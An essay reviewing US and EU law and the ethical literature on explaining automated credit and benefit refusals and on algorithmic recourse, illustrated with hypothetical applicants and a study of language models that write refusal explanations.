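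The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The bureau's notice, quoted by America's Credit Unions in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but directs the bureau not to enforce or rely on the guidance.

The withdrawal of the circulars probably affects enforcement more than what lenders owe. The circulars interpreted existing law, and the act, the regulation and the commentary all remain. The commentary, as quoted by the credit bureaus' trade association, the CDIA, requires a lender to "disclose the actual reasons for denial" even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness. So a lender that uses a neural network still has to give Ana accurate reasons, although the federal consumer bureau has withdrawn its explanation of what that involves.

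### Automated decisions under European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts companies from making solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows such decisions only if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes them necessary, or a law authorises them. Where the company relies on consent or a contract, the person can ask for human intervention, put their own case and contest the decision. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved", although, as *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) notes, the regulation's articles do not explicitly mention a right to an explanation.

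Because of the word "solely", these rules don't cover a refusal if an employee of Ana's lender seriously considers her application first. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives this gap as a reason why many scholars doubt that such a right would be effective.

In SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after a negative assessment from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA told the applicant her score and described its method in general terms, but it treated the weights as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. The ruling narrowed a gap that would have let the bank say it didn't know how the score was calculated, while the bureau, which did know, owed no explanation.

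In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

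The ruling also comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Ana's lender could comply by telling her that it would have approved her at 40% utilisation, which is much more useful than "card utilisation". But the Court didn't require this method or limit it to changes the person can make. Ben's lender could comply by telling him that he would have got the loan if he had never defaulted and had used less of his credit limit. The explanation also doesn't commit the lender to approving anyone who later reaches the stated values.

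### The new credit directive and Article 86

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, whose national rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages. It goes further than the GDPR because it applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. They can also express a view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses someone must tell them promptly and, where relevant, refer them to debt advice.

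The level of detail required in the explanation is still unsettled. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) treats the GDPR as an important guide to the directive because the two laws use similar language, but acknowledges that not everyone agrees. If the paper's view prevails, the Dun & Bradstreet ruling would also shape what lenders tell applicants under the directive.

A review would help Ana if the lender had her balance wrong. If her file is correct, the reviewer would probably find the same 1-point gap and confirm the refusal.

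The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must be one of the high-risk uses in the act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit assessment, according to the law firm Cobalt. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, but Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. It may therefore add little to the GDPR and the new directive for ordinary consumer loans.

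Article 86 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but a refused applicant probably can't use it in practice before 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, kept the general date. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, and for Annex III uses these don't apply until December 2027.

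Another provision may delay the right much longer. Under the amended Article 111, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the act generally covers a high-risk system already in use before the December 2027 date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If Ana's lender put its model into service in 2026 and doesn't significantly change its design, she may not be able to use Article 86 even in 2028. Operators of systems intended for public authorities, such as systems that decide on benefits, have until August 2030 to comply. No court has settled how these provisions fit together, but a refused applicant at the end of 2026 shouldn't count on Article 86.

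*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for Article 86 explanations that let people challenge decisions effectively. Such explanations could help an applicant contest a refusal without telling them what would lead to approval.

The table compares what the four laws require for a refused applicant.

| Law | Reasons | Counterfactual | Human review | Route to approval |
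|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Yes, the specific principal ones | No | No | No |
| GDPR, for automated decisions | Yes, an intelligible account of how the data led to the result | No, but one may be enough to comply | Yes, except where a separate law authorises the decision and sets its own safeguards | No |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Yes, on request | No | Yes, on request | No, though the lender may have to refer the applicant to debt advice |
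| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, the main elements, on request | No | No | No |

### Testing whether a named reason can change the decision

American lenders that use machine learning usually choose the reasons they give refused applicants with a feature attribution method such as SHAP, which divides responsibility for a prediction among the features. They list the features with the largest shares. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) shows that this can produce "reasons without recourse", features that lowered the score but that the applicant can't reverse the decision by changing.

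One cause is that attribution methods don't account for what people can change. Another is that a feature can strongly affect the score even when no possible change to it would take the person over the threshold. In one of their examples, an XGBoost model trained on the Give Me Some Credit data refuses an applicant. The four features with the highest SHAP scores include age, which the applicant can't change, and credit utilisation, which couldn't reverse the decision on its own however much it changed. The only two features that could reverse the decision on their own are monthly income and whether the person has several credit lines, and neither is among the four.

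Cheon and colleagues propose to rank features by their responsiveness score instead:

$$\mu_j(x)=\Pr\big(f(x+a)=1\;\big|\;a\in A_j(x)\big)$$

Here $A_j(x)$ contains every change the applicant could bring about by acting on feature $j$ alone, including side effects on other features. A program lists the resulting profiles, as in Kothari and colleagues' audits, and the score is the share of them that the model $f$ approves. A score of 0 means that acting on feature $j$ alone will never lead to approval, and 1 means that any permitted change to it will.

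Under the one-year limits used earlier, Ana can lower her utilisation to any of eight values, and the five from 40% down to 0% lead to approval. The score for utilisation is therefore 5/8. Income and time in the job both score 0, because one more step on either isn't enough for approval. A notice based on these scores would list only her card utilisation, which improves on both notices above.

The scores depend heavily on the limits. If the lender assumed that Ana could raise her income by up to $60,000, in steps of $10,000, five of the six possible raises would get her the loan. Income would then score 5/6 and move to the top of the list, although she would be no more likely to get such a raise. Cheon and colleagues point out that scores based only on limits that hold for everybody are upper bounds on how responsive a feature really is.

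A responsiveness score also doesn't tell Ana how far to go. In another of the paper's examples, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor would be approved with two loans, refused with one and approved with none. The number of loans scores 2/3. Someone who read "number of loans" on a notice and paid off two would still be refused, though paying off one would have been enough.

If every feature scores 0, the person either has no recourse or needs to change several features together. Cheon and colleagues suggest warning people who need to change several features not to treat them as independent. For people with no recourse, they suggest that the company could withhold the explanation and alert the model's developers or a regulator. Alerting a regulator seems useful, but an American lender can't withhold the principal reasons for a refusal. There is a good argument for disclosing them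 even without that requirement, since someone refused mainly because of age has no recourse but may well have grounds for a complaint.

### What lists of reasons and counterfactuals take for granted

It might seem that replacing "card utilisation" with "40% utilisation" would solve the remaining problem. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that both kinds of explanation depend on assumptions that are easy to miss. Several of them have already caused trouble for Ana:

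- **Each change corresponds to a clear action.** "Earn $60,000" isn't something Ana can simply do. She might change employers to get the money and lose her points for time in the job.
- **The training data show how to compare changes to different features.** The spread of incomes among past applicants doesn't reveal whether a raise is harder for Ana than paying off a card.
- **Features matter only to this decision.** Ana might raise her income by working evenings and have to give up a course or pay for childcare, which the lender's cost formula leaves out.
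- **The model stays the same.** Her 40% may not be enough if the lender raises its threshold before she returns.
- **More of a good thing never hurts.** The applicant with three loans shows how this can fail, since paying off a second loan undid the benefit of paying off the first.
- **The outcome is a yes or a no.** A lender may approve Ana at 40% but charge her a much lower interest rate at 20%. Advice aimed only at approval would hide that.

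Without these assumptions, the lender would have to know much more about Ana, including her family, health and plans, to suggest changes that suit her life. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox here, because explanations meant to respect people's autonomy would require the company to pry into their affairs or decide for them what is realistic.

Decision-makers also gain largely unchecked power over what applicants learn. There are usually many true reasons for a refusal and many changes that would reverse it, and the company chooses which to reveal. A lender that also sells debt-consolidation loans might prefer to tell Ana about her cards, while one that wants to hide its reliance on an embarrassing feature could leave it out of a counterfactual. Regulation B limits this a little by forbidding lenders to omit a principal reason, but it lets them choose the method that determines which reasons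 are principal.

The more useful an explanation is, the more it reveals about the model. Ustun and colleagues propose calculating how many flipsets would expose a model. This is one way to judge the risk, but it doesn't remove the conflict between informing applicants and keeping the model secret.

### Language models that explain refusals

Companies and agencies also increasingly use language models to write explanations. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) tested language models that explain refusals decided by fixed rules. In one case, a family applies for public housing in the United States with assets above the $100,000 limit and a home it could live in. Either fact rules the family out. The model Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the assets were too high and cited the right regulation, but didn't mention the home. If the family reduced its assets below the limit and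 reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

In the study, an explanation gives valid recourse if some change to the features it cites would reverse the decision without the person changing the request. When several independent rules each block a request, the explanation must cite at least one feature from each rule.

Arunkumar V converted seven sets of rules into programs, three from American benefit schemes (food assistance, public housing and student aid) and four from software that controls access to computer systems. The test used 420 refusals, 30 with several reasons and 30 with one from each set of rules. Twenty language models received the rules, the request and the decision, and by default had to explain the refusal in two to four sentences for an audit log. They answered each prompt five times. Another language model then extracted the features each explanation cited,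 and a program checked whether changing them could reverse the decision.

The table shows the share of explanations that gave valid recourse when a refusal had several reasons. Model size is in billions of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers.

| Models | Number of models | Valid recourse, range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, 8 to 21 billion | 11 | 23% to 70% |
| Open models, 27 to 32 billion | 4 | 44% to 97% |
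| Commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI | 5 | 92% to 99% |

Four of the open models rose from between 40% and 77% to between 89% and 99% when they could reason at length before answering.

The models gave valid recourse less often as the number of independent reasons for refusal grew. Even when the prompt asked for every rule behind the refusal, the smallest group of models gave valid recourse for 90% of refusals with two reasons and only 43% of those with four or more. The four open models that reasoned at length scored between 94% and 100% with two reasons and between 62% and 94% with four or more. The commercial models averaged 84% with four or more reasons. More effort helped the stronger ones, raising Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 76% to 93%, but it raised Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 76% to 78%.

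These figures overstate how often the advice would work, because an explanation counts as successful if any change to the features it cites would lead to approval, even a change it doesn't suggest. A notice that gave Ana "card utilisation" as a reason would pass the same test. When Arunkumar V asked three small models what the person should change and applied exactly those changes, 17% to 21% of the explanations led to approval. When 13 models addressed the person who had made the request, the share ranged from 8% to 56%.

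Checking whether the stated reasons are true doesn't show whether acting on them would reverse the refusal. Three language models acting as judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a high mark for correctness, and those marks barely distinguished explanations that gave recourse from those that didn't. The best judge distinguished them well when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. A lender or agency that checks its notices only for accuracy could therefore approve many that lead people to a second refusal.

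The simplest remedy was to add a sentence to the prompt asking for every rule that caused the refusal. This raised the rate of valid recourse by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that started below 90%. Asking the model what the person should change made almost no difference. The most reliable method was to compute all the reasons from the rules and have the language model put them into words. With this method, three small models averaged 95% valid recourse. A decision-maker can do this whenever it has the rules in a form that a program can run.

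The refusals came from possible combinations of features, not from real applicants, so the study doesn't show how often people get misleading explanations. The benefit rules are also simplified, and they work differently from the credit score at Ana's lender, where a strong feature can make up for a weak one. An applicant who breaks a rule that bars them outright is refused, however strong their other features are.

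Many of the simulated applicants were in Ben's position. Depending on the scheme, 45% to 86% of the benefit refusals with several reasons couldn't be reversed without changing something the applicant can't change, such as citizenship. The study didn't measure whether the models' output included this information.

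## Whether recourse is owed, and whether it is the right remedy

None of these laws gives a refused applicant a route to approval. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue, based on the way people plan, that people without such a route lack something essential to a good life.

Someone who wants a holiday in Hawaii next year may need to take a course to get a certificate, use the certificate to get a second job, and save for the ticket from that job. Signing up for the course makes sense only if this person can count on each step leading to the next, foresee what might go wrong and put it right.

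1. People pursue many of their goals through chains like this, which can take years.
2. Algorithms and bureaucracies control many of the links, including loans, professional certificates and visas.
3. A refusal therefore damages everything that depended on that link. Someone refused a car loan may also lose the job they meant to drive to, and with it the means to support a family.
4. People have little reason to start such chains unless they expect to be able to reverse refusals. They need to expect this in advance, before they know which refusals will come.
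5. Someone who enjoys recourse, in the broad sense, is in this position. Recourse is therefore a basic good for anyone in a society that such systems help to run.

The fourth step relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of a modally robust good, which secures a benefit both as things actually go and across many other ways they might go. For example, an honest person tells you the truth today and would still tell it if lying served them better, while someone who merely happens to tell you the truth today gives you the same benefit without that security. People who have a robust good also gain peace of mind, because they needn't fear losing the benefit when circumstances change.

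Pettit wrote mainly about individuals, but Venkatasubramanian and Alfano extend the idea to institutions. A fail-safe nuclear reactor has layers of safeguards, so it stays safe even if a part breaks or an operator makes a mistake. An institution that offers recourse similarly protects people's plans against refusals.

Another argument for recourse doesn't depend on its benefits. In the tradition of Immanuel Kant, human dignity rests on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life. Respecting it means making the rules people live under understandable to them, and one way to do that is to tell them what would have produced a different result.

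The argument makes a good case that recourse is valuable, but showing that Ana's lender owes it to her takes a further step. If three lenders use different models, Ana may be able to plan safely without advice from any of them, because she can go elsewhere. If all three rely on the same credit score, being refused by one effectively means being refused by all. The case for a duty to offer recourse therefore seems strongest against an agency or company that people can't avoid.

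### Robodebt

Alfano illustrates the argument with Australia's Robodebt scheme, writing before the Royal Commission into it had begun its work. By his account, the scheme affected nearly 5% of households, and the government faced almost two billion dollars in repayments. Some people lost their homes, and the harm to mental health ranged from stress to suicide.

Many of the victims lacked the education, legal expertise or technical knowledge to show how the algorithm had gone wrong, and struggled to get a human to listen. Alfano adds that people have no good reason to apply for benefits if the authorities may falsely accuse them and leave them no reasonable way to clear their names. So the lack of recourse can also harm people who have not been accused.

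Robodebt supports only part of the theory. Alfano says it would have been better not to use the system at all, or to use it only to advise human staff after it had been independently audited and improved. He calls recourse a second line of defence, after making systems accurate and refusing to use bad ones. Even with perfect recourse, half a million people would have had to prove they had done nothing wrong.

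### Someone who never uses it, and someone who can't afford to

It may seem odd that recourse could help a person who never gets refused. Suppose Ana is considering a training course for a job she can reach only by car, and she needs the loan to buy the car. The course costs her 3 units of effort, the job is worth 10, and she has a 25% chance of approval. If a refusal would be final, the course is worth

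$$0.25\times10-3=-0.5$$

to her, so she doesn't take it. Now suppose she knows that she could reverse any refusal with 4 units of effort. The course is then worth

$$0.25\times10+0.75\times(10-4)-3=4$$

and she enrols. One time in four, the lender approves her straight away and she never uses her recourse, but without it she wouldn't have taken the course. This works only if she knows about it beforehand. Recourse that exists but that nobody has told her about would leave her decision unchanged.

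Secure people gain less from recourse. If Ana had a 90% chance of approval, she would enrol anyway, and recourse would raise the value of the course only from 6 to 6.6. This fits Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's emphasis on precarity, a condition in which a small shock can make someone lose a home or a job. They cite a Federal Reserve report on 2015, which found that 46% of American adults couldn't cover a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something.

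If reversing a refusal took 9.5 units, Ana would still do it once she had finished the course, because the job is worth 10. But before starting the course, she would expect to lose slightly by taking it, so she wouldn't start. An auditor would count her as having recourse, even though it would no longer support her plans. On this argument, a decision-maker does very little for people by offering them all such a demanding route.

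Venkatasubramanian and Alfano accept this. They describe a would-be pilot whose eyesight is too poor to qualify without risky surgery. Recommending the surgery would suggest that people who decline it have only themselves to blame. They propose a cap on effort. If even the easiest route exceeds the cap, the notice would still describe it but warn that it is probably too demanding. Ben's notice would describe his easiest route, which includes earning $65,000, and warn that it may not be worth attempting. The decision-maker could also count how often applicants hit the cap, and a high count would suggest a need for wider reform.

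Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, are wary of letting a system decide what is too hard for someone. The system usually knows little about the person's circumstances, and people who are told that a route is too hard may give up on something they could have done. The capped notice partly addresses this concern because it still includes the route. It seems better for the notice to state the likely time and effort and let Ben decide whether the route is too hard.

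If the lender can prove that an applicant has no way to get approved, it should tell them. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) point out in *Explanation Hacking* that knowing which possibilities are closed also helps people plan. If Ben learns in March that he can't get a car loan this year, he can look for a job on a bus route.

### What good advice would have to do

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien argue that recourse advice is a recommendation, not an explanation. An explanation should help people understand why the model refused them, whereas a recommendation should help them reach a goal. The same statement may do one and not the other, so even advice that describes the model accurately needs ethical standards of its own.

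They take theirs from the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen first developed. It judges how well off people are by what they are really free to do and to be. A capability is a real opportunity, such as being able to cycle to work, whether or not the person ever does it. People differ in how well they can turn the same resources into opportunities. Suppose a colleague of Ana's has an identical file but looks after a sick parent. The lender's formula assigns option A 4 units of effort for both of them, although the colleague may have no spare money or time.

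By this standard, advice is good if the person is really free to follow it, so the options should also differ in ways that matter to people. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien suggest varying how long the options take and how many resources they need. Options A and D both cost Ana 4 units, but A requires her to pay off more debt, while D lets her pay off less and wait longer. In a survey they cite, only 16 of 60 recourse algorithms were designed to offer diverse options, and most works treat diversity as numerical distance between profiles. But too many options can make it harder to act on any of them.

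Sullivan and Verreault-Julien also say it is unclear why gaming is a problem from the applicant's point of view. They argue that a trick that gets people something they value expands what they can do, and that any reasons against it come from other people's interests. This seems to overlook how gaming can harm the applicant. If Ana reaches 40% by borrowing from her brother, she may end up with a loan she can't repay, which would narrow her options for years. Their own recommendation to favour the advice that most improves people's lives gives the applicant a reason of her own to prefer improvement to gaming.

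### Whose interests the advice serves

The decision-maker usually chooses which of many true counterfactual explanations an applicant sees. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call it "explanation hacking" when the decision-maker has an ulterior motive for that choice. They compare it to p-hacking, in which researchers adjust an analysis until the result looks statistically significant.

In their example, a bank refuses a 65-year-old a loan mainly because of age. The bank could tell the applicant that someone five to ten years younger would have got the loan, or that $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income would have been enough. Only the second statement offers recourse, but it hides that age was the main reason for the refusal.

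Advice can also reflect judgements about how to live. A recommendation to cut non-essential spending may include church donations or family gatherings. Huang and Grote add that institutions can use recourse advice to steer people's financial and educational choices, which some may find paternalistic even when the choices are in people's interests.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want every decision to come with an explanation of its main reasons, whether or not the person can act on them. They would still allow advice, but would label it as a recommendation. They also want the designers of explanation methods to record their assumptions in advance, as scientists do when they preregister a study, so that others can audit them.

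This would help, but a company could hack the main reasons too. Ana's two "principal reasons" under American law changed when the lender compared her with a different group. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh don't provide a way to find the main reasons in a complex model, and they concede that counterfactual methods may be unsuited to finding them. Publishing the method in advance limits hacking only if the company can't change the method to suit each case.

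Huang and Grote object that Kenji would have grounds for complaint even if race wasn't the main reason for his rejection. They would let refused applicants put their own what-if questions to the model, but only a limited number, because unlimited questions could expose private data or the model itself. Case workers would help applicants choose the questions.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, by contrast, want to move away from interfaces that let people browse counterfactuals in real time. Huang and Grote's proposal seems right for someone challenging a decision. A person looking for evidence of discrimination ought to be motivated, although a motivated search is worrying when a company uses it to make a refusal look good.

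Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that people could plan and contest decisions better if they understood why a decision is correct than if they could see how the algorithm works. If Ana learned why heavy card use predicts default, she could choose a change that actually lowers her risk. She would still need to know that 40% is enough before deciding when to reapply.

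### Who has to change

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's main moral objection is that recourse advice puts the responsibility on the refused person. They imagine a fire that spreads quickly through an apartment building because the developer broke safety rules by using flammable materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire wouldn't have spread if they had kept furniture away from the walls and installed several fountain walls. The tenants could even do this in their next home. That explanation would still be absurd, because it takes the flammable building as given.

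Recourse advice likewise takes the model as fixed, even though it may be unfair. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh mention reoffending scores, which may partly reflect how the police patrol a neighbourhood. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, argue that relying on algorithmic systems is procedurally unjust against a background of structural injustice. If so, telling people how to satisfy the system doesn't make its use fair. Budde and colleagues warn that recourse could lead to people being blamed for not reversing a refusal when nobody gave them an option they could carry out.

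Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, asks how an applicant's goal came to seem worth pursuing. Recourse usually begins after someone has fixed the goal, such as a loan or a place on a course, and leaves this question out. Ana's lender can tell her how to get the loan, but she might be better off without one.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano anticipate the complaint that recourse distracts from deeper problems and burdens the people with the least time and money. They reply that societies can reduce precarity and offer recourse at the same time. They also say that recourse already exists, but mostly for the privileged, and that the aim is to distribute it better. For example, rich people pay lawyers to cancel parking tickets, and powerful people get their children into prestigious universities on sham athletic scholarships.

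The second reply is less convincing than the first. A cancelled ticket may be a benefit worth sharing, but a sham scholarship takes a place from someone else and should be abolished.

Research on the models themselves offers a better reply. Boxer and Neill acknowledge that recourse advice can subtly shift responsibility onto individuals, but argue that designers share it through the model they provide. Recording only recent defaults, as Ustun and colleagues suggest, would change the lender's rule, and Ben would only have to wait. Recourse can therefore expose an unjust rule if an auditor sees the results for everyone, but if each refused person sees only their own advice, the pattern stays hidden and the objection stands. Neither the advice nor the audit resolves Ji's question of whether the goal is worth having.

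### Correction before tasks

In ordinary English, having recourse often means being able to dispute a decision. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh complain that researchers have given the word a narrower meaning, which may make their advice look more ethical than it is. Giving a list of tasks to someone who was wrongly refused can even make things worse.

If Ana's file showed an outdated balance and the lender advised her to stay in her job for four more years, she would not learn of the error and would wait four years for a loan she already qualified for. Huang and Grote make the same point with a mortgage applicant whose file contains a wrong debt-to-income ratio. Such errors are more or less random, so nobody can ensure that the counterfactual explanation will mention them. It is much simpler for the bank to ask applicants to confirm their records and rerun the model if anything is wrong.

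Some errors don't appear in the file. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a vegan named Yaojun. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, and Huang and Grote say patients with this condition tend to have too much iron. The model may be accurate for most people and still be wrong about him. If he took the counterfactual explanation as advice and gave up his vegan diet, he could harm himself.

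They ask applicants who contest a decision only for evidence strong enough to trigger a review, rather than to overturn the decision. This is sensible, because the decision-maker holds most of the information needed to settle the matter. Applicants may still need expert help to recognise such evidence, as Yaojun's case shows.

Refused applicants often can't tell whether they need a correction or advice. Since a recourse action may take months, the decision-maker should check the record for errors before recommending one. Applicants who follow the advice should keep their right to challenge the original refusal.

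### Decisions where advice fits badly

Predictions of reoffending are a hard case for recourse. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien cite work on a simplified model built from COMPAS data, in which changing a person's race was one of the more common ways to reverse the prediction. That would be strong evidence for challenging the prediction, but a defendant couldn't follow it as advice. A defendant in custody also can't take a job or move house to improve a score.

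*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, leaving the decision to a non-human entity can itself be an injustice, even if human experts agree with the result, because human dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the decision. On this view, the court owes the defendant a judge who takes that responsibility, and better advice wouldn't repair the wrong. Advice could still help a prisoner who wants parole, for example by naming a treatment programme that would really lower the risk of reoffending.

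In medicine, the advice that would help a patient gain priority depends on how the hospital ranks patients. If it treats the sickest first, a patient would move up the list by getting sicker, which nobody should recommend. If it gives priority to those who would benefit most, it might reasonably tell someone that giving up smoking before an operation would help. A patient with no such option still needs care, perhaps of another kind.

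Other refusals protect third parties. An airline owes a would-be pilot an honest eye test and a clear standard, but the passengers' safety limits what else it can offer. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien also note that, under some theories of justice, it is fair for people to bear burdens they deserve, so a route that is hard for someone isn't always unfair.

When places are scarce, one person's success can mean another's refusal. Khotanlou and colleagues contrast judging recourse as an individual right with judging how well the whole system turns limited places into opportunities within people's reach. Nobody can guarantee the right to everyone when refused people outnumber places. But a system that maximises total opportunities could repeatedly leave the same people with no way to reverse their refusals, so they could not plan. Refused applicants should at least get an accurate estimate of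 their chances, so they can decide whether to try.

### When someone else bears the cost

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to a summary from their research group, MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*. A general right to recourse would require more, so the same objections apply to it. Huang and Grote reply that critics who drop individual explanations, for example in favour of independent safety checks on models, leave individuals with no role, but they don't say how much cost is tolerable.

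Whether recourse is owed probably depends on what the duty would require. At the least, a decision-maker owes applicants the correction of a false record, and expense is a poor excuse because the mistake isn't the applicant's. Telling Ana that 40% would have been enough takes little computation. The main risk is that others will copy or game the advice, and that risk is small when the lender can check balances itself. Changing the model so that people like Ben have a route to approval may make it less accurate, sometimes much less, so the duty to do so seems weaker for one lender among many than for a public agency with no competitors. No lender owes a loan to someone who is still likely to default, since the default would hurt the borrower as well.

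If the law only required lenders to offer recourse to every refused applicant, they could comply by setting requirements that almost nobody can meet. They could also put conditions on loans they would otherwise have approved outright. A duty to disclose what would have been enough for approval, and to correct errors, would give them less room to do either.

Keeping a promise to one applicant can disadvantage others. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a student who spends a year retaking classes to reach the grade average required for a computer science degree, then finds that the requirement has gone up. They suggest borrowing from criminal law. Under the American ban on retroactive laws, the old requirement would apply to this student until a stated expiry date. Under the European principle of *lex mitior*, the student would get whichever requirement is more lenient.

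If the degree has a fixed number of places, though, honouring the old rule displaces newcomers, as it would at Ana's lender. The argument from planning can't settle this conflict, because the newcomers have made plans too. Reserving places for returning students helps both groups plan only if the university announces the number in advance.
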